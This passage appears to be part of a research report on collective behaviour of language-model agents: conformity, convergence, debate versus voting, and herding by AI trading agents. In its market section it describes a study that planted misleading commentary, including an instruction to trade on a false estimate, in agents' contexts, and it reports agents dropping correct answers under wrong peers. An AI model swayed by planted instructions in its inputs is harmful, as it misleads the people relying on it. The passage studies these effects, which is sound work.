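In the standard theory of the naming game, each agent has a fixed preference, and groups can only amplify it. The other two effects occur only when agents' preferences change with their memory, as Llama 3.1 70B's did with Q and M.

Groups running on different models could also start with similar choices and settle on opposite ones. Agents running on any of the four models were about equally likely to start with "her" or "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

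Larger groups were more predictable. The next table shows how often GPT-4o groups that reached consensus settled on "African" over "White".

| Agents in the group | Share of groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Flint and colleagues found this pattern for every model and word pair, but the group size at which the winner became certain varied widely. For Llama with "short" and "tall", two agents were enough. For QwQ with "Black" and "White", chance still affected the result in groups of nearly 10,000. Size could also change which word a group favoured. Llama groups reversed their agents' preference for "straight" only when they had six or more members.

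Group size matters because chance differences in the agents' first choices average out in larger groups. If agents make their first choices by coin flip, the split typically misses 50–50 by about 16 percentage points with ten agents, but by only about half a point with 10,000. A small group can therefore settle on whichever word happened to start ahead. In a large group, no word starts far ahead by chance, so a slight pull towards one word, repeated over many encounters, decides the result.

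A group's choice can be predictable without matching its members' initial preferences, though. A group of 10,000 agents may settle every time on the word they initially disfavoured.

To explain the certainty, Flint and colleagues derived an equation for very large groups:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the second counts agents entering it. The group stops changing when the two balance.

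For most combinations of model and word pair, unanimity on the favoured word is stable. In some of these cases, unanimity on the other word is stable too. When both are stable, a large group whose agents start with empty memories always reaches the favoured word, but a group that has already agreed on the other word can stay there.

Some groups never agreed, although agents were rewarded for matching. Large Llama groups often kept using both words when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". According to the equation, unanimity on either "less" or "more" is unstable, so a group that gets close to agreement moves away again. A few small QwQ groups also failed to agree when choosing between "husband" and "wife".

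Group size seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment, since larger groups found it harder to agree on k or z but became more certain in the naming game. The difference probably comes from how much an agent reads. In the letter experiment, an agent in a group of 1,000 sees 999 choices, while in the naming game it sees only its last five encounters, however large the group is.

The simulations were also simplified in that each group contained only one model and any agent could meet any other, whereas agents on a fixed network would keep meeting the same neighbours. In a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices, the groups' biases still grew with size, but whether interaction also reverses preferences in that version needs further testing.

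Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning that the group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences. They make no claim about which word is better.

### Groups stuck on the side they lean against

De Marzo and colleagues use the same phrase for a different situation, in which a majority keeps a group on the side its agents lean against. They again used the visible list and groups of 50, but replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", and a few were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". They tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

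Their response curve adds a preference h to the majority force:

P(A) = (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]) / 2

The preference h is on the same scale as m, A's lead over B. An agent with h = 0.2 prefers A, and is equally likely to choose either option when B leads by 20 points, or 60 to 40.

The starting split can strongly affect which option a group of Gemma 3 27B agents settles on. When a group began evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", it settled on self-identification in all 25 runs. When 70 to 80% of the agents began with biological sex classification, some runs settled on each option. When 90% began with it, nearly every run stayed with it.

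Other groups always returned to the same option, regardless of how they started. Gemma agents returned to "renewable energy" rather than "fossil fuels", and Llama 3.1 8B agents returned to "gender self-identification".

A large group can get stuck if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is easier to read as the agents' behaviour when they see an even split:

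| β | A group can get stuck on B if agents who see an even split choose A less than |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% of the time |
| 2 | 74% of the time |
| 3 | 93% of the time |

At β = 3, a group can stay on B indefinitely once enough agents have chosen it, even if each agent picks A nine times out of ten when the group is evenly split.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. A test of the prediction used 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten groups on each pair, with 95% of the agents starting on the side they leaned against. The formula largely separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they recovered. Larger groups may be slightly more likely to get stuck, because agents' preferences tended to weaken as the list grew longer, while β held steady or rose.

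Temporarily adding stubborn agents can also move a group into the stuck state. In one run of the gender question, the experimenters added 35 agents that always supported the second option to a group of 50. The group switched to that option and stayed there after the stubborn agents were gone. On the renewable energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases fewer than 10% of agents were enough, a much smaller minority than 35 agents beside 50. They add that agents respond to the majority they see, so a few agents that post often could have the effect of a larger group.

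Mixing models may not do much to prevent convergence. The nine models' preferences were mostly positively correlated across the opinion pairs, and more strongly within a model family, so agents running on different companies' models would often lean the same way. The experiment didn't test mixed groups, because every group ran on one model.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the stuck groups as supporting positions that their members would reject in isolation. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because its baseline is the side a group reaches from an even start, and h comes from agents already reading a list of other agents' opinions. They report no test of the same agents answering alone. "Misaligned" is also too strong a word for a group that has settled on dogs.

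The set-up probably encouraged conformity too. The prompt contained nothing about the topic except a list of names and opinions. An agent couldn't see which side it had supported before, and it replied with only its opinion. All five versions of the introductory wording produced S-shaped curves, but β and h varied enough that a group could get stuck under one wording and recover under another.

### Do more capable models follow the majority more or less?

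The findings on model capability seem to conflict. More capable models followed majorities more consistently in the letter experiment but stayed closer to their own independent choices in the song experiment.

Perhaps agents have no preference between k and z, so a capable agent uses the only cue it has, the majority's choice. An agent choosing a song can also consider the lyrics and its persona's taste. If this were the full explanation, capable models' stronger tendency to follow majorities should disappear once the options mean something.

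The tendency persists in the opinion experiment, where the models have preferences. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. In all three, the larger model had the higher β on most opinion pairs, although the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. The larger model's preferences were slightly stronger in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and substantially weaker in Qwen2.5. A strong preference still protects a group, as the renewable energy result shows.

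In the formula, β multiplies both the agent's preference and the majority's lead. An agent with a low β therefore chooses more randomly, following both the crowd and its own preference less reliably. The next table compares two agents that both prefer A by h = 0.2.

| Others choosing B | Chance of choosing A at β = 1 | Chance of choosing A at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
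| 80% | 31% | 8% |

Both agents are equally likely to choose either option when 60% of the others choose B. The high-β agent is more likely than the other agent to keep to its preference below that point and to choose B above it.

The starting point therefore matters much more for groups of high-β agents. A large group with β = 1 drifts to about 87% for A wherever it starts. With β = 3, it ends almost unanimous for A from an even start, and almost unanimous for B if most agents start with B. The song worlds began with every count at zero, which is closer to an even start, while the opinion groups that got stuck began with a large majority on the other side. Capable models could look independent in the song experiment and conformist in the opinion experiment while behaving the same way in both. This is an argument by analogy, since the formula covers two options and the agents had 48 songs.

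Reasoning may also explain some of the difference. Most of the models that diverged least in the song experiment reason before they answer. The letter experiment used older models that don't. In the opinion experiment, the models that can reason ran with reasoning off or at its minimum.

Giving some songs a false head start, as van de Rijt did with people, would help separate these explanations. If capable models recover only with reasoning switched on, reasoning protects them. If they fail to recover either way, they probably seemed independent in the original experiment because the counts started at zero.

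## When a question has a right answer, does interaction help or hurt?

The previous experiments, which used songs, letters and opinions, had no right answers. When a question has a right answer, agents that read one another's messages can correct errors or spread them, and experimenters have observed both.

### Groups that argue about mathematics

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026) ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents through eight rounds of messages. Each group ran on one of four fairly small models: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Two thirds of the groups answered competition mathematics problems with two options. Each agent in these groups had read the worked solution to a different problem, which gave it some expertise. In the other groups, agents with personas drawn from real survey respondents said whether they agreed with a political statement, such as "Mandatory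 vaccination violates bodily autonomy".

Each agent exchanged messages with a few neighbours, some friendly and some unfriendly. These relationships existed only in the prompt, which grouped messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their source. In every round, all the agents read their neighbours' latest messages and answered the question five times. Each then wrote two sentences giving its most frequent answer and its main reason. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

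In all four models, wrong majorities on the mathematics problems became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong, though Llama improved less than the others. Llama groups also drifted towards one of the two answer labels regardless of what it stood for, and the share favouring the other label fell from 39% to 16%.

The first-round vote is a good independent baseline here. An agent without memory or messages gets the same prompt every time, so its answers shouldn't change on average, and the improvement must come from the messages.

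But the experiment's design left the agents plenty of room to improve. El and colleagues kept only the problems on which the agents' answers varied most, and they told the agents to give a gut answer without any working. Other agents' reasons then supplied some of the working that the prompt had ruled out. The experiment didn't test whether a single agent might have gained as much from thinking for longer.

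### One update, worked by hand

El and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts each agent's next answer. Let F be the number of an agent's friends who favour A minus the number who favour B, and let U be the same difference among its opponents. Then

h = g + (β₀ + β₊)F + (β₀ − β₋)U

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

- g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. A positive g favours A.
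- β₀ is the pull that any neighbour exerts, friendly or not.
- β₊ is the extra pull of a friend.
- β₋ is the push away from an opponent's answer, which works against β₀.

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the letter experiment, with separate weights for friends and opponents.

Suppose an agent leans slightly towards B, with g = −0.4, so that it would pick A 40% of the time without any messages. Two of its three friends favour A, so F = 1. Both its opponents favour B, so U = −2. For illustration, let β₀ = 0.4, β₊ = 0.4 and β₋ = 0.6. A friend then has a weight of 0.8 and an opponent a weight of −0.2:

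h = −0.4 + 0.8 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−2) = 0.8

The agent picks A 69% of the time. Its friends alone would raise the figure to 60%, and its opponents' support for B pushes the agent further towards A. If β₋ were only 0.2, the opponents would instead pull the agent slightly towards B, and it would pick A 50% of the time.

In the fitted formula, a friend's weight ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across models and types of question. An opponent's weight never exceeded 0.73, and it was clearly negative only for GPT-4o mini on political statements. Calling a source an opponent therefore weakened its pull but seldom reversed it. That helps to explain why groups tended towards consensus, since a lasting split needs opponents who repel each other about as strongly as friends attract. (El and colleagues rescaled the inputs before fitting, so these weights are only a rough guide to relative strength and don't belong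 in the hand calculation.)

### Do correct answers pull harder?

A second version of the formula gave separate weights to neighbours with correct and incorrect answers. In all four models, friends pulled harder when they were correct, and opponents pushed harder when they were wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, the extra pull of a friend was 1.03 if the friend was correct and 0.77 if not. El and colleagues think this is why groups moved towards the truth.

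There is another way to read these weights. Suppose a correct friend pulls with weight 1.1 and a wrong one with weight 0.9. If an agent has R correct friends and W wrong ones, their combined pull towards the truth is

1.1R − 0.9W = (R − W) + 0.1(R + W)

The first term is ordinary majority-following. The second depends only on how many friends the agent has, whatever they say. So the same weights could arise if correct messages were more persuasive, or if agents tended to find the correct answer once they had a discussion to read. The formula can't easily distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include the content of the messages.

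The political statements give some reason to take the second explanation seriously, because groups also drifted in a consistent direction where no answer was correct. Agreement was the left-leaning answer to six of the twelve statements in the table and the right-leaning answer to the other six, so a habit of agreeing can't explain the drift.

| Model | Right-leaning groups, first round | Right-leaning groups, after eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
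|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | just under 53% | 13% | 15% |

GPT-4o mini groups mostly started on the left and still moved right, so they weren't just amplifying their initial majority. Twelve statements are too few to establish a general political tendency, but the drift shows that interaction can bring out a leaning that the first answers don't reveal, much as agents in the naming game developed preferences after a few encounters. On mathematics problems, such a leaning may happen to favor the correct answer.

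### Predicting a single group

El and colleagues scored the formula's predictions on a scale where assuming every agent keeps its current answer, or always predicting the same answer, would earn 50%. On new questions, the formula scored 75 to 86% when predicting one round ahead and 61 to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from only the opening answers.

El and colleagues also tested a group of 64 agents, half running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both from 2026. The formula scored 80% on mathematics and 82% on political statements when predicting one round ahead. It scored 67% on mathematics when predicting from the opening answers alone, compared with 71% for a simpler formula in which agents follow the average of the whole group. They report only these prediction scores for the mixed group, so it is unclear whether newer models also move towards correct answers.

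Chance limits how well any formula can predict a single group's outcome. When El and colleagues ran the same agents four times with the same question and network, the runs often ended differently. One run might keep its majority while another reversed it. The formula was better at predicting how common each outcome would be, with an average error of about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on political statements.

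### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports a less favourable result. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers of six scripted peers and answered again. The peers all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were mixed, with three correct and three each giving a different wrong answer.

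The experimenters measured harmful revision, the share of correct answers that became wrong, and beneficial revision, the share of wrong answers that became correct.

| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
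| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with mixed peers, peers who were unanimously wrong raised the rate of harmful revisions by 47 percentage points, while peers who were unanimously correct raised the rate of beneficial revisions by only 19. The experimenters conclude that agents are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. The correct answer already led in the mixed condition, so the baseline included some of the benefit of having correct peers. With unanimous peers, the rate of harmful revision was 62.9% and the rate of beneficial revision was 51.5%, a gap of 11 points. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers about equally often whether they were right or wrong. The other three models were misled more often than corrected, but the questions they first got wrong were probably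 harder.

The peers also gave no reasons, only statements such as "I go with (B)". In another test, peers with titles such as "research director" backed one answer and the rest backed another. As the titled side grew from one peer to five, the share of agents switching to its answer rose by about 30 percentage points when that answer was correct and 28 when it was wrong. Correct answers had almost no advantage over wrong ones, unlike in the groups that exchanged reasons.

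When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, errors that had been scattered also became concentrated. Of the initially wrong answers, 57% changed to the one the peers gave. This matters for a later vote because scattered errors seldom outnumber the correct answer.

A dissenting peer can make an agent less likely to adopt an otherwise unanimous group's wrong answer, even if the dissenter is also wrong, according to the review in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

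Asking agents to think step by step cut the rate at which unanimous wrong peers misled them from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the agents also accepted fewer corrections. Among the other methods tested in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, those that helped agents resist wrong peers generally made them less receptive to correct ones.

### A cascade built from language models

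In the economists' cascade model, too, agents see only each other's choices, not the evidence behind them. Jain and Krishnamurthy built agents that satisfy the model's assumptions in an early application to language models, *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (2025). In each agent, a language model reduces a text, such as a product review, to a few features. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these features with the earlier agents' choices and picks the best answer. The tasks included judging the quality of a product and identifying people who spread hate speech.

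Jain and Krishnamurthy proved that a sequence of such agents always ends in an information cascade, even if the agents share a limited number of their private observations.

However, the separate program does the Bayesian reasoning, so the agents have the economic model's weakness by design. The proof doesn't show that language models would end up in a cascade if they weighed the evidence themselves.

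### Debate or a simple vote?

If discussion can both correct and mislead, a group might do better to skip it and take a majority vote on its members' first answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this simple vote with debate, in which five agents answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again for two to five rounds before the majority decided.

The table shows accuracy for agents running on Qwen2.5 7B, with a two-round debate in which every agent read all the others.

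| Task | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Judging chatbot replies | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
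| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

Voting had the higher average, but only because of the two mathematical tasks. Debate scored slightly higher on four of the other five and tied on the fifth. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting scored higher on five of the seven tasks. Longer debates lowered the average for both models. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, tested on two tasks, the best debates came within half a point of voting on one and tied with it on the other.

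Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent gives an option one point whenever it sees another agent choose it. An agent with three points for the correct answer and two for a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. If the five agents it observes are also correct 60% of the time, it adds an average of three points for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, which brings the expected tally to six to four, still 60%. A process like this, whose expected value stays the same from one step to the next, is called a martingale. It resembles the running total without floors, where early luck sets a share that persists.

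Debate in this model leaves average accuracy unchanged but makes the agents less independent. If five independent agents are each correct 60% of the time on a two-option question, the majority answer is correct 68% of the time. If they debate until all five agree, their average accuracy is still 60%, so the group is correct only 60% of the time.

The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so that correct and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Average accuracy did stay roughly flat in the experiments, but group accuracy on arithmetic was 76%, which is lower than a single agent's and worse than the model would suggest.

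### When does discussion improve on the vote?

El and colleagues' groups also began with a vote, and discussion improved on it. The accuracy of the first answers may explain much of the difference from the arithmetic task. When five agents answer a two-option question independently and each is correct 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. El and colleagues chose contested two-option problems, which would include many cases like this, where only discussion could correct the majority. In the arithmetic task, agents were usually correct, and their errors could be spread over many different numbers. A vote removed nearly all of these errors, while discussion gave them a chance to spread from one agent to another.

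Neither method does much to correct errors that all the agents share, since the discussion may then include no agent that can object. Discussion helps when at least one agent has the correct answer or useful evidence and the others can recognise it.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate improves when agents hold on to correct answers. In one version, any agent that reached the correct answer kept it for the remaining rounds. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, well above that of a simple vote. The experimenters had to supply the correct answers, so this is an upper limit and not a usable method. When they instead told agents to keep any answer that matched the majority, accuracy improved but was still slightly lower on average than the vote's.

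In some tasks, agents can test an answer they don't already know to be right. An agent that finds Birch losing records can publish its test, and the other nine can run it before they change their votes. The arithmetic results suggest that being able to check an answer isn't enough, since agents could have redone those sums and debate still lowered their accuracy. An agent has to run the check, and the group has to give the result more weight than the number of agents on each side.

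## Do AI trading agents herd in markets?

In the experiments so far, agents lost nothing by copying, since the tenth agent to pick Alder got the same library as the first. In a financial market, each purchase pushes up the price, so traders who copy late pay more for an asset whose price may already reflect the good news. Copying is therefore often a poor investment, and results from experiments with songs or exam questions may not carry over to markets.

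### When does copying pay?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested language models in a laboratory market that economists had already used with people. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but the conclusions are their own.

In the basic version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then buys one unit, sells one or does nothing. A market maker, the dealer on the other side of every trade, sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far.

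The signals are as reliable as the tests in the library example, where two early choices of Alder were enough to start a cascade. Here, two early purchases raise the price to about 84. A third trader with a bad signal thinks the asset is worth 70, so they should sell. A trader's estimate is always above the price after a good signal and below it after a bad one, so traders do best to follow their own signals and no cascade starts.

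Herding can be profitable when the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news. In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that news has changed the asset's value. If there is no news, the asset is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. If there is news, 95% of traders get a signal. The market maker therefore gives any single trade a 14% chance (0.15 × 0.95) of coming from an informed trader, and moves the price only slightly. But a trader who gets a signal knows that there is news, and that the earlier trades probably reflect other traders' signals.

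The next table follows from the paper's formulas. "Value" means the asset's expected value to a trader with a bad signal.

| Purchases so far | Price, news certain | Value, news certain | Price, news uncertain | Value, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 93 | 84 | 62 | 83 |

When news is certain, this trader should always sell because the price is always above the asset's value. When news is uncertain, the trader should sell after one purchase but buy after two, because the asset is then worth 69 and costs only 58.

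### How language models traded

The human results come from an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. Hansen and Lee repeated it with agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B or Amazon's Nova Pro, one model at a time. Each agent could read the price, the past trades, and its own earlier decisions and reasons.

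In each period, every agent stated what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one. An agent that makes the same trade either way is ignoring its signal. It is herding if that trade matches the majority of earlier trades, and contrarian if it goes against the majority. Like an independent baseline, this method shows directly whether an agent's private information affects its choice.

The table gives the percentage of decisions of each kind, with the four models averaged.

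| Decision | People, news certain | AI agents, news certain | People, news uncertain | AI agents, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both signals | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follows one signal, does nothing on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Herds | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Trades against the crowd | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Same trade on both signals, no majority to follow | 5.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
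| Does nothing on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trades against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The AI agents never herded in either version, so they herded less than the professionals. The human rates of herding and contrarian trading are estimates from a simulation by Hansen and Lee, because Cipriani and Guarino did not publish the exact split.

The averages don't show how much the models differed when news was certain. Llama agents followed both signals 98% of the time and Claude 3.7 agents 71%, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro agents did so less than 40% of the time and often chose not to trade on one of them.

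### Why the agents never followed the crowd

When the news was uncertain, herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the AI agents' decisions, but the agents never herded in those cases. The professionals herded in about a tenth of the cases where it would have been most profitable for them.

The agents' explanations suggest that most ignored the earlier trades. In one case, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. A Claude 3.7 agent reasoned that a good signal made the asset worth 70 and a bad one made it worth 30, so it would buy on the first and sell on the second. Given the earlier trades, the asset was actually worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the agent should have bought either way.

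This habit can explain most of the results. With uncertain news, the price stayed near 50. It passes 70 only when purchases outnumber sales by six, so an agent that values the asset at 70 or 30, depending on its signal, will nearly always follow that signal. With certain news, a single purchase takes the price to exactly 70, and an agent with a good signal sees nothing to gain by trading. When purchases outnumber sales by two, the price reaches 84 and the agent sells regardless of its signal, which makes it a contrarian.

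Llama's agents didn't herd either, but they rarely gave this calculation as their reason, and about 31% of their explanations mentioned the market's trend or past trades. Hansen and Lee caution that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

In a third version, the price stays at 50, which is closer to the economists' original cascade model. Traders should then herd whenever purchases and sales differ by two or more, but the agents still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions. So language models can fail to form a cascade even where careful reasoning would produce one.

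This is very different from the exposure tests, where agents often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' replies. The prompts may explain some of the difference. The trading agents were given the exact reliability of their signal and a price to compare it with, so they could decide with a short calculation, and they saw other traders' actions without any arguments. Nobody has varied these features separately to see which matters.

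### Prompting agents to herd

A bank that uses trading agents would probably tune them for profit. Hansen and Lee approximated this by telling the agents when herding was the best choice. With uncertain news, the agents then herded in 47% of their decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. They still missed many opportunities, since herding was now optimal 82% of the time.

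Hansen and Lee then simulated 100 periods of trading, with traders making each kind of decision as often as in the experiment. When traders behaved like the untuned agents, prices moved close to the asset's true value. When they behaved like the agents tuned for profit, prices usually got there faster, but a few markets ended almost 100 points off because a herd had formed around wrong signals. Tuning agents for profit could therefore make a market more accurate most of the time and badly wrong occasionally. However, the experimenters knew when to tell the agents to herd only because they had designed the market, and a bank would not know this.

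The agents also depended on familiar labels. In the main experiment, the good signal was white and the bad one was blue. When red meant good and green meant bad, the agents followed both signals only 51% of the time, compared with 99% when green meant good. With red as good and green as bad, some of Llama's agents herded, and Claude 3.5's agents traded against their signals in every decision. Claude 3.7, the newest of the four models, was largely unaffected. The agents still mostly followed their signals when Hansen and Lee varied the payoffs or gave them personas such as "professional trader". Extending a session from eight to twenty trading periods produced no herding.

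These four models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may use the trading history better. If they do, they could herd more, because herding is sometimes rational in this market.

Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, argues that almost all the information an AI agent can get is public, so it is unclear what its private signal would be in a real market. The experiment gives each trader an independently drawn signal, but two agents at different banks may misread the same company report in the same way. Liu also points out that the human benchmark predates 2009 and that traders may have changed since.

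The laboratory's market maker also combines the traders' information, which traders have to do themselves in many real markets. It updates the price after each trade using Bayes' rule, so agents that ignore one another still contribute their signals to the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual process, in which traders learn from the price, combine this with what they already know and trade again. Agents that never learn from the price would be poor at combining information this way, even though they don't herd.

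### Agents that read the same documents

Traders can make similar trades without copying one another. In the ICLR workshop paper *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song (2026) studied agents that look up documents before they trade. The agents all saw the same minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, had the same cautious risk limits, and could not communicate. Song varied only the fraction of documents that the agents had in common, from none to all.

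As this fraction rose, the average correlation between two agents' actions increased from 0.04 to 0.41. Ten agents are equivalent to about 7.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.04 and about 2.1 at 0.41, by the formula for correlated votes from the start of this report. The agents' combined position also became more volatile, but their average profit didn't consistently improve.

This result is better described as correlated behaviour from shared sources, which becomes correlated error if the documents are wrong. Song calls it herding, as do many studies of financial markets, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because no agent could see what another had chosen. The agents also couldn't influence each other through prices, because Song tested them on past market data.

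Giving these agents different documents would make their trades less alike, but hiding their trades from one another would have no effect. In a live market, though, the two mechanisms could combine. If agents with the same documents all buy, the price rises, and agents that follow trends may then buy in response.

### When the shared information is wrong

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) let AI agents' orders move the price. All the agents in a market ran on the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 model, and traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. Every agent received an estimate of the asset's true value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The larger the share of AI agents, the more closely the price followed the true value. The agents all responded to the same information,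 and their agreement helped because that information was accurate.

The experimenters then added eight pieces of commentary to every agent's context in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. After the jump to 120, an agent that believed this would value the asset at less than 100 and sell when it should buy. In markets with only AI agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three models when the commentary was mixed and generic.

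A single agent would probably have made the same mistake after reading this commentary, so the experiment shows correlated error rather than herding. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the agents may have just been following it.

Another part of the study compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each order explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured the correlation between the remaining parts. Averaging across more models reduces only the variation they don't share. A single model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 was shared, so adding models could cut the variance by only about half.

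The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that better models can make a market riskier. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that shared misinformation is harmful. Seven models give 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The scenarios also varied in recent price trends and analysts' views, so two capable models that responded sensibly to the same analyst would count as correlated. The market simulation included only three models, which is too few to establish that the damage grows with capability.

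### How much AI trading is there?

Official assessments treat herding by AI traders mainly as a future risk. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present a systemic risk. In the letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, she added that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

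By June, Breeden was warning more specifically that trading agents could amplify volatility if they all reacted to the same signal in the same way at once, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). That risk is closer to what Song and Ross and colleagues studied than to the herding that Hansen and Lee looked for and didn't find.

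Adoption may be further along in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents as becoming active traders on Kalshi and Polymarket. These markets also depend on traders making independent errors.

Simulations can isolate a mechanism, but they can't measure how much it moves real prices. The two simulated markets with moving prices each contained a single asset whose true value the experimenters set. Ross and colleagues note that real markets have related assets, institutional limits, and traders who adapt to one another. It can also become harder to find a buyer when many traders want to sell, or a seller when many want to buy. These features could amplify or dampen the effects.

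Real trading records lack an independent baseline. The Bank of England is working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when trading agents would herd or act alike, and whether changing the goals firms give them would help prevent this.

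## Does it matter who can see whom?

In Hansen and Lee's market, every trader saw every earlier trade, and most of the other groups discussed so far were almost as open. Working systems are often more restricted. A reviewer may report only to an orchestrator, and an agent on one team may never read another team's messages. Such an arrangement can be described as a network, which is a set of agents joined by links. Two linked agents are neighbours, meaning they can read each other's answers or meet.

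### Averaging opinions

The simplest theory of influence in a network comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each agent starts with an estimate, such as the chance that Alder is the better library. In every round, it replaces that estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates, using weights that never change. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that under mild conditions all the agents end up with the same estimate, a weighted average of their first ones.

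These final weights can be very uneven. Suppose agent A puts a weight of 0.8 on its own number and 0.1 on each of the other two, while B and C each put 0.8 on A's number and 0.2 on their own. Let c_A, c_B and c_C be the weights of the three first estimates in the final one. An extra round of averaging at the start doesn't change where the group ends up, so the weights must satisfy

c_A = 0.8c_A + 0.8c_B + 0.8c_C

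c_B = 0.1c_A + 0.2c_B

The weights add up to 1, so c_A is 0.8, and c_B and c_C are each 0.1. A therefore has 80% of the weight in the final opinion. The next table shows what happens if the agents start at 90%, 50% and 70%.

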